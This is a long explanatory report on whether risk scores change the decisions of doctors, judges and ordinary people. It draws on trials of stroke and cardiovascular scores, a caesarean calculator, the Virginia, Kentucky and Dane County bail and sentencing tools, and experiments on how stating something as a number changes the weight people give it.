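In Karlsson and colleagues' trial, the stroke rates were almost identical, at 49 strokes and similar events per thousand patients with the tool and 47 without it. The tool led doctors to prescribe anticoagulants to about 1.6 percent more patients, or roughly 130 of the 8,300 in its group. If each of them had a 4 percent yearly risk of stroke and the drug prevented two thirds of their strokes, it would prevent three or four strokes in a year, far too few for the trial to detect. Patients in the group with the tool had fewer serious bleeds, 12 per thousand against 16, but this was probably due to chance, since more of them were taking a drug that causes bleeding.

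Amin and colleagues report a much more impressive result, an 89 percent reduction in strokes and other clots. But the result rests on eight events, so it would be weak evidence even if the count were right, and the count looks wrong.

Its 16,056 patients must include the 14,800 in Karlsson and colleagues' trial, yet that trial alone reported almost 50 such events per thousand. Amin and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

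The trial by Oldgren and colleagues is the strongest test of whether better estimates lead to better outcomes. Earlier studies had found the ABC-AF scores well calibrated and more accurate than traditional scores. The researchers planned to enrol 6,500 patients but stopped at 3,933 because deaths seemed to be rising among higher-risk patients whose doctors used the scores. Over a median of 2.6 years, the group with the scores had 3.18 strokes or deaths per hundred patients a year, compared with 2.67 under usual care. The rates of major bleeding were 2.82 and 2.61. Chance could explain both differences, and the trial recorded only 27 percent of the events it needed.

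The results don't show that the scores harmed anyone. About 86 percent of the patients were already taking an anticoagulant when they joined, so there were few decisions left to improve. The scores mostly changed the choice of drug. Use of the anticoagulant dabigatran rose from 5 to 33 percent in the group with the scores, but the researchers later admitted that they had overestimated how much the choice between drugs would matter. A well-calibrated score can't help much when nearly every patient should take an anticoagulant and the available drugs are about equally good.

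HAS-BLED may help more when doctors use it as the guidelines intend. In mAFA-II, a Chinese trial, doctors used the score to manage bleeding risks as part of a programme run through a phone app. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* reports major bleeding in 2.1 percent of those patients and 4.3 percent of patients with usual care, and more patients in the programme kept taking their anticoagulants. The score's own contribution is unknown, because the app was only one part of a broader change in care and, as Oldgren and colleagues point out, the patients who had it were younger and healthier.

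### Heart attacks and statins

Cardiovascular risk scores have a longer record. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Kunal Karmali and colleagues pooled 41 randomised trials that compared care with and without the scores. The results differed by outcome.

Risk scores changed prescribing most. About 16 percent of patients whose doctors had a score started or increased a cholesterol-lowering drug, compared with 11 percent of the others, and the figures for blood pressure drugs were 17 and 11 percent. Risk factors improved slightly, with systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) nearly 3 mmHg lower on average and total cholesterol 0.1 mmol/L lower. Heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events were about as common with a score (5.4 percent) as without one (5.3 percent). The reviewers considered most of this evidence low quality.

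The pattern makes sense if the scores work but have a small effect. Suppose that five more people in every hundred take a statin, that each has a 20 percent risk over ten years, and that the drug cuts it by a quarter. The extra prescriptions would then prevent about one event for every 400 people in a decade. Few trials are large or long enough to detect an effect this small. Oldgren and colleagues cite a larger trial that offered cardiovascular screening and preventive treatment to some of its more than 46,000 men and found no effect on long-term mortality.

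Cardiovascular medicine also provides a rare test of giving doctors a risk estimate without a recommendation. In *Providing clinicians with a patient’s 10-year cardiovascular risk improves their statin prescribing*, Sekaran, Sussman and colleagues (2013) mailed descriptions of invented patients to American primary care practitioners and randomly varied whether they included the ten-year risk. They reported that prescribing improved when the risk was included. This is the best evidence in this section that an estimate alone can improve a doctor's judgment. However, the practitioners judged written cases with the number in front of them and no patient asking about side effects, whereas in a busy clinic they might never look at it.

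### When a prediction starts a conversation

Cancer doctors at the University of Pennsylvania used risk estimates to prompt conversations about what patients wanted from their remaining treatment. Many patients with advanced cancer die without having had such a conversation, partly because doctors misjudge how long they have left and partly because doctors consider it suitable only near death. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested a system that predicted which patients were likely to die within six months. Each week, clinicians received an email comparing their number of such conversations with their colleagues', along with a list of high-risk patients due in clinic. They also received text reminders on the day of the appointments. Groups of clinicians started using the system at different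 times, in random order.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports the final results for 20,506 patients. Conversations took place at 13.5 percent of visits by high-risk patients, up from 3.4 percent. The share of patients who received chemotherapy or similar drugs at the very end of life fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent.

When the prediction crossed a cutoff, it prompted the doctor to ask the patient about her priorities, which no score can supply. In the terms of the threshold formula, the estimate of p led the doctor to find out H and B. Crossing the cutoff did not commit anyone to a treatment, so a patient who wanted every possible month could still continue chemotherapy.

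The trial combined the predictions with peer comparison and reminders, so the reminders might have worked nearly as well with a list that the doctors drew up themselves. The fall in late chemotherapy is good news only if it matches what patients wanted, which treatment rates alone can't establish. Some doctors may have taken a patient's place on the list as a hint to stop treatment. Even with the system, most visits by high-risk patients included no recorded conversation. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* describes a trial the researchers have since designed, which sends prompts to patients as well as clinicians.

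### When a prediction closes one

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another for her next birth or try for a vaginal birth. A successful attempt avoids the risks of repeat surgery, but a failed one leads to an unplanned caesarean during labour, which is usually more dangerous than a planned one. In 2007 a US research network published a calculator that estimated the chance of success from the woman's age, body mass index, obstetric history, and race and ethnicity. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* reports that the calculator predicted lower chances of success for Black and Hispanic women.

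The calculator was meant to inform a discussion, but some hospitals and practices set a minimum score for supporting an attempt at vaginal birth. This applies the same weighing of benefit and harm to every woman. Let G be how much better a successful vaginal birth is for the woman than a planned caesarean, and L how much worse an unplanned caesarean is. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is higher than L / (L + G), the same formula as the treatment threshold. A minimum of 60 percent is therefore right only if L is one and a half times G. A woman who wants several more children has more to gain from avoiding repeated surgery, and might put G at three times L, which makes her threshold 25 percent. If her predicted chance of success were 55 percent, the hospital would refuse to support an attempt, even though her chance was more than twice her own threshold.

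An attempt at vaginal birth after a cesarean can require emergency surgery at any hour, and not every hospital has the staff. That gives a hospital a reason to refuse all attempts, or to refuse women with a high risk of a dangerous complication such as a tear in the womb. It is a weak reason to refuse women because their chance of success is low, which is a different risk. In 2021 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised that a low score should not be a barrier to attempting a vaginal birth.

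Critics objected even more strongly to the use of race. Two women of the same age, weight and history could receive different predictions, and a cutoff could mean that only one was refused. The statistical reply was that race had predicted success in the data used to build the calculator, but those data partly reflected how hospitals had treated Black and Hispanic women. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* reports that a version adapted for use outside the United States left race out and performed better. The research network removed race from the calculator in 2021.

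*Automating Racism*, a study based on interviews with women as they encountered the calculator during pregnancy, argues that the new version didn't solve the whole problem. It treats every earlier caesarean as if it had been medically necessary, although Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary ones. Most of the interviews came from two Californian sites that had no cutoff, so the study can't show how many women were turned away for scoring below one.

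Later evidence suggests that the old calculator may have steered some women towards the riskier option. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that Black and Latina women had more life-threatening complications after planned caesareans than after successful vaginal births, while white women had similar rates after both. This comparison understates the risk of planning a vaginal birth, because a woman can choose only to attempt one, and Black women whose attempts ended in an unplanned caesarean had the highest estimated complication rate of all. To advise a woman properly, a doctor would need to know the risks of all attempts, including failed ones, as well as her chance of success.

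## Did risk scores change how judges sentence and detain?

Doctors who ignore a stroke score usually share its designers' aim of preventing strokes and dangerous bleeds. Judges may have other aims, because they also have to consider blame, which a reoffending score doesn't measure. A judge who departs from the score may be predicting badly or may be pursuing one of those other aims. Giving the score more influence would help courts if judges are predicting badly, but it would reduce the weight given to any other aims they have.

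### How a score reaches the judge

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies a tool that Virginia adopted statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. After the conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor adds up points on a worksheet. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison add only nine. Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the state's sentencing commission set the cutoff to select the 25 percent with the lowest scores. If the total is below the cutoff, the officer or prosecutor ticks the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. Alternative punishment usually means probation, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison.

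Judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) earlier, when they decide on what terms to release someone who has just been arrested. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA separately scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", release on a written promise with no deposit.

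COMPAS, the tool in Eric Loomis's case, belongs to a private company that keeps its formula secret.

| | Virginia's nonviolent tool | PSA | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment, marital status | Nine facts about age and criminal history | Up to 136 facts |
| Outcome predicted | New felony conviction within three years | Missed court date, new crime, new violent crime | New arrest within two years |
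| Cutoff | The lowest-scoring 25 percent | Set by the local formula | Bands of low, medium and high risk |
| Recommendation | Alternative to jail or prison | Cash bail or signature bond | None |

None of the three gives the judge a probability. Courts have mostly given judges a cutoff and advice instead. A tick on a cover sheet or a score of five out of six only ranks the defendant against other people. A doctor who knows that a patient has a 4 percent yearly risk of stroke can compare it with a treatment threshold, but a judge who hears "high risk" has to guess whether that means 20 percent or 80.

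### What may a judge do with a COMPAS score?

Loomis objected to the use of COMPAS at his sentencing on the grounds that he couldn't check its secret formula, that the score described people who resembled him rather than Loomis himself, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three objections in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the facts that went into the score, that the judge had plenty of other information about him, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but *Assessing Risk*, an article on sentencing tools, predicts that defendants will raise the due process question again.

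The Wisconsin court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as decisive on whether the person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must warn that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority defendants as high risk. Judges may still consider the score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison or when setting the conditions of supervision.

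These rules are hard to apply consistently, because a judge who decides whether to divert someone from prison is deciding whether to imprison them. The court also allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine the outcome, and an appeal court can't observe how much weight a judge gave it. Loomis's sentencing judge had cited the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision when ruling out probation, and later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but one case can't show it. Researchers can estimate the effect of scores on sentences by comparing thousands of similar defendants whose scores differ slightly.

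### A tick in a box

Stevenson and Doleac measured the tick's effect by comparing Virginia defendants just below the cutoff, who got the tick, with those just above it, who had almost the same score but didn't. In the tool's first two years, defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, in a group whose average sentence was just under 11 months. Defendants on either side had similar ages, records and recommended sentences, and there was no obvious sign that officials had adjusted scores to get people under the cutoff.

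By the tests at the start of the report, this is displacement, because a point or two of risk can't justify nearly two more months in jail. But the scale was small. Judges followed the recommendation for only 44 percent of the defendants who had a tick, and gave an alternative punishment to 16 percent of those who had none. Judges could easily ignore the tick because it widened the range of sentences that complied with the guidelines. A judge who chose the ordinary jail term also complied and didn't have to explain the choice.

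The tool did not achieve what the legislature wanted. Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed after 2002 for eligible defendants and for those whose offences or records made them ineligible. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of eligible defendants with the lowest predicted risk but rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest, and total incarceration hardly changed. The commission had meant the tool only to find people who could safely stay out of jail, but judges seem to have also treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher.

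The researchers found no reliable fall in reoffending after Virginia adopted the tool. Imprisoning high-risk people in place of low-risk ones should have reduced crime, since prison did stop some offending. Defendants just above the cutoff, who spent more time locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

One reason is that the score predicted reoffending poorly. Given one offender who was later convicted of another felony and one who wasn't, it rated the first as riskier about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The researchers' more complex model, which used more data, including race, reached only 59 percent. The defendants were fairly similar, which made them hard to rank, so the same method might do better with a more varied group.

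The other reason is that judges were more lenient with young defendants. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to receive an alternative punishment, with or without a tick. Even so, after the tool arrived, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12 percent.

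### What if judges had obeyed?

In a revised version of the study, published under the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. They simulate compliance in four ways in the appendix. If every defendant with a tick had stayed out of jail and prison, the share of eligible defendants behind bars would have been 19 percentage points lower. If those facing prison had instead served a year in jail, it would have been 7 points lower. Another simulation also lowered the share by 7 points, and the last raised it by 5, but average sentences were shorter in all four.

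Compared with before the tool, defendants under 23 would have been 8 to 16 points more likely to be behind bars relative to older defendants, partly because fewer older people would have been in jail. The estimated change in the gap between Black and white defendants ranged from 2 points narrower to 3 points wider, and chance could explain all of these figures. The 2019 paper did not simulate how much crime would have followed, because nobody knows what the people in prison would have done outside it. The simulation therefore can't show whether the extra freedom would have been worth any added crime.

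The two versions agree on most points but differ on some that matter here:

| | 2019 working paper | Published version and appendix |
|---|---|---|
| New felony convictions within three years | Up about 1 point, statistically significant | Up 0.8 points, possibly by chance |
| New felony charges within five or seven years | Weak evidence of a fall | No evidence of a fall |
| Strict compliance, all defendants | Results only for gaps by age and race | Less incarceration in most versions |
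| Strict compliance, under 23 relative to older | Up 15 points | Up 8 to 16 points |

One measure in the appendix is less favourable to the tool. When the three years are counted from release instead of from sentencing, new felony convictions rose by 1.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance. New felony charges showed no clear rise over the same period, so there isn't enough evidence to conclude that the tool increased crime.

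The tool's influence also faded. After the first two years, the jump in sentences at the cutoff was usually too small to distinguish from zero. The share of ticked defendants who received an alternative punishment fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia's judges varied widely in how they used the tool and disagreed about whether they should. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the result, while 38 percent said they relied mainly on experience.

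### Can a recommendation protect a judge?

Virginia's other tool, for people convicted of sexual offences, worked in the opposite direction. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and no score lowered it. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants just above the first cutoff, but average sentences for rape fell by about a quarter because judges became more lenient with defendants who scored low. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports this fall, along with a rise in sentences for sexual assault.

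Several judges explained to the researchers that a judge may lose their job if someone they release commits a terrible crime, but will probably never hear about it if they imprison someone harmless. A low score gives the judge a second opinion to point to if a person they release does commit such a crime.

Kentucky is a better test of this idea. The state has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. By early 2011 its checklist gave up to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. An official read the details of the case to a judge over the phone, often including the risk level, and the judge set bail within minutes. In June 2011 a new law recommended releasing everyone at low or moderate risk without a cash payment. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional.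 A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from shortly before the law until mid-2013. After the change, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants without payment about 50 percent more often, relative to high-risk defendants. Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases, so the recommendation alone raised such releases by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff. Releases without payment also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low risk without the score.

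Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face. In her model, a judge demands money if

P(m) × C(m) > P(d) × C(d)

where P(m) is the chance that the defendant will offend or miss court if released without payment, and C(m) is the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens. P(d) is the chance that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail, and C(d) is what that costs the judge. Suppose P(m) is 20 percent, C(m) is 5, P(d) is 50 percent and C(d) is 1 (all invented). The left side is 1.0 and the right side 0.5, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, C(m) might fall to 2. The left side is then 0.4, and the judge releases the defendant, whose risk hasn't changed.

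If this is right, the recommendation changed how judges weighed harm and not what they predicted, but it did so by reducing the weight they gave to their own fear of criticism, which shouldn't count anyway. A simpler explanation also fits the data. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to decide how much risk the public should accept. The legislature certainly made such a choice. About 90 percent of defendants fell below the cutoff of 14, although judges had been releasing only 32 percent without payment. A cutoff of 4 would have matched their existing practice.

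The change did not last, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that the effect had shrunk by 2016. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first major study of the reform, found only a small increase in the number of people who left jail before trial, along with more missed court dates and more pretrial crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that neither Kentucky's reform nor Virginia's had much effect on incarceration, and that responses varied widely among judges in both states.

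Those differences widened racial gaps. Suppose judges in a mostly white county go from releasing 30 percent of defendants without payment to releasing 60 percent, while judges in a county with more Black defendants stay at 30. The statewide gap in release rates between Black and white defendants grows even if every judge treats both groups alike. Stevenson and Doleac report that such uneven adoption explained most of the increase in racial gaps in Kentucky. But some judges also treated the two groups differently. Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

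### A randomised trial in Dane County

Researchers in Dane County could observe what judges did without the tool, whereas those studying Virginia and Kentucky had to reconstruct it. The Dane County researchers calculated the PSA for every arrested person but showed it to the judge in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed the early data in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. They also found hints that the PSA made decisions milder for women and stricter for men with high scores.

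Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, using a new method to count the judge's mistakes. Such mistakes are difficult to count because nobody can observe whether a person who had to pay bail would have committed a crime without it. Because the trial was randomised, however, its two halves should contain about the same share of people who would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. If the judge releases more of those people when the PSA is available, unnecessary bail must have fallen by the same amount. The increase can be measured because court records show how many people the judge released and how many of them were arrested again.

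When the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, the decision differed from it in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, but it did not significantly change how often the judge made either kind of error, imposing unnecessary bail or releasing someone who was then arrested for a new crime. The same was true for men, women, white and non-white defendants separately. Because the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, what the judge learned from it could have affected decisions made without it and hidden a small benefit. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests partly to reduce this problem.

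They also asked whether the PSA would have done better alone. When it disagreed with the judge, it was usually harsher, and following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is. The researchers made this weight explicit:

Total cost = missed offenders + L × unnecessary bail

Whether a judge or a formula makes better bail decisions can depend on L, which is how bad one unnecessary demand for bail is compared with one missed offender. A missed offender is someone released on a signature bond who then commits a crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 100 cases a judge misses 20 offenders and imposes 15 unnecessary bails, while a formula misses 18 and imposes 25. Each one's total harm is the number of missed offenders plus L times the number of unnecessary bails. If L is 1, the judge's total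 is 35 and the formula's is 43, so the judge does better. If L is 0.1, the totals are 21.5 and 20.5, so the formula does better.

With the real data, the judge was clearly better than the PSA for anyone who thinks unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offender (L ≥ 1.78). At lower values of L, the data did not show which was better. The PSA was not clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, an open language model now well behind the best systems, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

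Showing the judge the PSA only for people with high scores and a warning of violence would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point. The gain is small, and the results are interim, based on about 40 percent of the trial's cases and on one county.

### Are overrides mistakes?

In the simulation of New York bail described earlier, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated large gains from replacing judges with a model. They counted the release of a risky 19-year-old as a prediction error, which is correct if the judge thought the teenager was safe. But if the judge knew the risk and thought a teenager deserved another chance, a better prediction would not have changed the decision.

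Stevenson and Doleac looked for the reasons behind overrides by comparing Virginian defendants who had the same score and the same recommended sentence. They first checked whether judges were correcting the score, by being stricter with people whom their own more detailed model rated as riskier. They found no sign of it. (Their model used only recorded facts, so it could not detect a "broken leg" that the judge learned about in court.)

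The characteristics that predicted overrides were mostly ones that might make a judge merciful. In the published appendix, sentences were about 23 percent shorter for defendants under 23, 12 percent shorter for women and 7 percent shorter for people without jobs. The worksheet adds points for youth and unemployment, so judges were partly offsetting those points. Sentences for young defendants rose far less than strict compliance would have required, even before the judges who responded most to the tick. Those judges evidently paid attention to the tool, so their leniency is hard to attribute to general distrust of it.

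This makes mercy the more likely explanation for the age pattern, and many courts would accept it as a reason for leniency. But judges may instead be mispredicting, by assuming that a 20-year-old will soon grow out of crime and underestimating how much he will commit first. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling judges the actual reoffending rates for each age and checking whether the leniency persists.

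No lawful aim explains why Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for their own risk model, which included race. Some unrecorded feature of the cases might account for part of it, but the discretion that lets judges spare the young also seems to let them treat Black defendants more harshly. The 2019 paper found no clear statewide change in the racial gap in sentence length after Virginia adopted the tool, but the gap widened by about 17 percent in the courts where the tick had most influence. Part of the widening came from the scores, which were higher for Black defendants on average, and part from judges, who more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores.

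A judge may override a recommendation for diversion even when he agrees that a defendant should stay out of jail, because the county has nowhere else to send him. Research that Stevenson and Doleac cite suggests that judges divert low-risk defendants more often when their county offers an alternative such as mental health treatment.

Bail judges have less room to appeal to other aims, because the law requires them to set the lowest bail that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court, but they seem to do so anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), by the sociologist Sino Esthappan, examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy shape their use of pretrial scores. *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), by techyes, summarises the findings and reports that many judges accepted or rejected a score based on their own moral views of the charge.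 Some thought the tools underrated certain gun charges or long juvenile records, which could be a fair criticism of the prediction or just a wish to punish those defendants more. Fear of blame is harder to defend. Albright cites evidence that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime, even though that arrest isn't evidence about the person in front of them.

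We can't infer which explanation is right from the number of overrides, because that number depends heavily on where officials set the cutoff. Kentucky's legislature set one far more lenient than its judges were, so judges there overrode it to require money bail. In Dane County, the formula was harsher than the judge, so overrides were usually decisions to release someone. The number also depends on how free people are to disagree with the tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that US immigration officers almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone. That doesn't show the tool was right, and the paper suggests the officers may have complied because they lack a judge's independence.

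Even when a judge overrides a risk score out of mercy, the decision may harm someone else. The young Virginians whom judges spared were more likely than older defendants to commit another felony, and the victims had no say in the decision. A judge could reasonably accept that risk for the sake of a 20-year-old's future, but the worksheet didn't show whether to expect two or twenty extra felonies for every hundred people spared.

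## Does showing a number change what people care about?

When a Virginia judge jailed a defendant whose risk score was just above the cutoff, she may have come to believe that he was riskier than he looked, or she may have begun to care more about risk. The tool is meant to correct beliefs, but if it also made risk count for more against his youth or his degree of blame, it changed a weighting that the law had left to her. Court records can't separate these effects because judges don't write down the probability they have in mind, but experiments can if researchers measure what people believe as well as what they decide.

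### Better predictions, different priorities

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an online experiment designed to test this. About half of the 2,140 American participants played judges and decided whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The others played government officials and decided whether to approve loans for home improvements. Detention prevents some crimes and missed court dates, but it jails people whom no court has convicted. Refusing risky loans saves public money, but it defeats the purpose of a programme for people who can't borrow cheaply from a bank. The researchers used real records of defendants and borrowers to build a risk model for each setting. Each model estimated risk as a percentage, in steps of ten, without recommending a decision.

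The researchers had a quarter of the participants only predict risk and the rest only make decisions, and showed the model's figure to some people in each group. They then used the average prediction for a defendant as an estimate of what the deciders believed about him. They kept the two tasks separate because asking people to predict risk makes them think about risk, which could produce the effect the researchers were looking for.

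If the figure changed only beliefs, people who thought a defendant had a 30 percent risk would detain him equally often with or without it. They didn't:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no figure | Detained, with figure | Loan refused, no figure | Loan refused, with figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

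The people playing judges became more responsive to risk, detaining fewer of the defendants they considered safe and more of those they considered dangerous. The people playing loan officials became stricter at every level of risk.

The model made predictions more accurate in both settings. Participants put the average applicant's chance of defaulting at 38.5 percent without the model and 24.3 percent with it. Only about 15 percent of these borrowers had defaulted. Green and Chen estimated by simulation that the lower risk estimates alone would have cut refusals from 22 to 15 percent, but refusals rose slightly, to 23 percent.

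In the bail setting, showing the figure reduced detention overall, from 44.5 to 42.1 percent, but it helped white defendants more. In the simulation, the change in how people responded to risk lowered detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, which widened the gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Black defendants in the data had more recorded arrests and missed court dates on average, so more of them were at the risk levels where seeing the figure made people harsher.

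Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Afterwards, Green and Chen asked them to divide 100 points among the aims that a judge or loan official should consider. People who had seen the figure gave 30 points to preventing crime by detention, and the others gave it 31. Those who had seen the figure even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Surveys that ask judges how much a score influences them, like the one in Virginia, may therefore be weak evidence of its real effect.

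The loan result depends on whether the predictors' answers represent the deciders' beliefs. Doctors' stated percentages were a doubtful guide to what they prescribe, and the same could be true here. People who give a 38.5 percent default risk when a researcher asks for a number may not have such a high risk in mind when they approve a loan. If the deciders already thought most applicants were fairly safe, the model's estimates gave them little new information, and refusals could have stayed steady without any change in priorities.

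Green and Chen answer that refusals rose for almost half of the applicants whose predicted risk fell, and that the same figure is unlikely to have moved predictors and deciders in opposite directions. But if deciders mostly ignored the figure, refusals would rise by chance for about half of the applicants anyway. Deciders didn't ignore it completely, since applicants whose predicted risk fell further tended to do better.

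People in the bail experiment may have relied more on their guesses about defendants because a model supported those guesses. That would be reasonable, since a rough guess deserves less weight, and it would sharpen their judgment without changing their values. Green and Chen considered this explanation and found that people who saw the figure reported no more confidence than the others. But those people had also failed to notice that they were responding to risk differently, so their reports about themselves are weak evidence. The experiment is convincing evidence that a figure can change decisions in ways that better predictions don't explain, but less convincing evidence that the figure changed what people value.

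### The same score for a labourer and a technician

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave each of 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a drug case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. In two versions the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version for each defendant included risk information, which was the same for both men.

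| Chance of jail or prison | Labourer | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the researchers' explanation at length. They suggest that poverty can make a man seem to a judge less to blame for what he did, but also more likely to do it again. Without risk information, the judges may have thought mainly about blame and gone easier on the labourer. Seeing the score reminded them of risk, and his poverty began to count against him.

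The average across the two men was about 53 percent with or without the score, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have concluded that the score had no effect. The small overall effects in real courts could hide similar shifts, although the Dane County trial showed no clear change in errors by sex or race.

Green and Chen note that this experiment can't separate beliefs about risk from the weight given to it, because nobody asked the judges how risky they thought each man was. Skeem and her colleagues suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to interpret the same score as a higher risk for the labourer. If so, the score distorted their estimate of his risk without necessarily changing their priorities. The size of the reversal is also uncertain, because only about 85 judges saw each version. The researchers chose a case that could reasonably end in either probation or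 prison, where irrelevant facts are most likely to affect the sentence, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom.

### Swapping the numbers

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) avoided having to measure beliefs by keeping the information the same and changing only which part of it was given as a number. In 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants, people chose between options that were each better in one respect.

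In one experiment, participants chose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Of those who saw the ratings as numbers, 51.6 percent chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0 percent of those who saw the prices as numbers.

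| Choice | Option | Chosen when its strength was a number | Chosen when its weakness was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee to promote | Likelier to advance, likelier to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% |
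| Worker to hire, for real money | Better maths score, worse angles score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity for a real donation, national sample | Better finances, worse community score | 56.0% | 25.9% |

The researchers call this quantification fixation, which means giving a consideration more weight because it is stated as a number. Twenty of the experiments showed it, though the effect was weak in one, which recruited only 236 people through social media. The remaining experiment tested a possible explanation.

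The promotion experiment is the most useful here because it also included people who saw both considerations in the same form. Participants chose between an employee who was more likely to advance and one who was more likely to stay. When both considerations were numbers, 27.9 percent chose the first employee, and when both were in words, 32.7 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share rose to 44.2 percent when only the chance of advancement was given as a number, and fell to 21.8 percent when only the chance of staying was. The instructions told participants exactly what the words meant (for example, "almost certain" meant 95 percent), so vagueness can't explain the shift.

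The mistake can cost people money. In the hiring experiment, participants earned more if the worker they chose did well in a trivia game, and the maths score predicted trivia performance better than the angles score did. Participants who saw the angles score as a number earned about 6 percent less.

### Why would a number count for more?

Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easier to compare. Subtracting 80 from 95 is easier than judging the distance between "very good chance" and "almost certain." To test this, they asked people to choose between two plans for a park, one with a greater benefit to the community and the other more efficient, and varied how easy the scores were to compare. With easy scores, such as 75/100 and 25/100, showing the benefit as a number instead of the efficiency raised support for the first plan from 75.0 to 84.1 percent. When the same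 values were written as 51/68 and 23/92, support fell slightly, from 78.4 to 72.7 percent.

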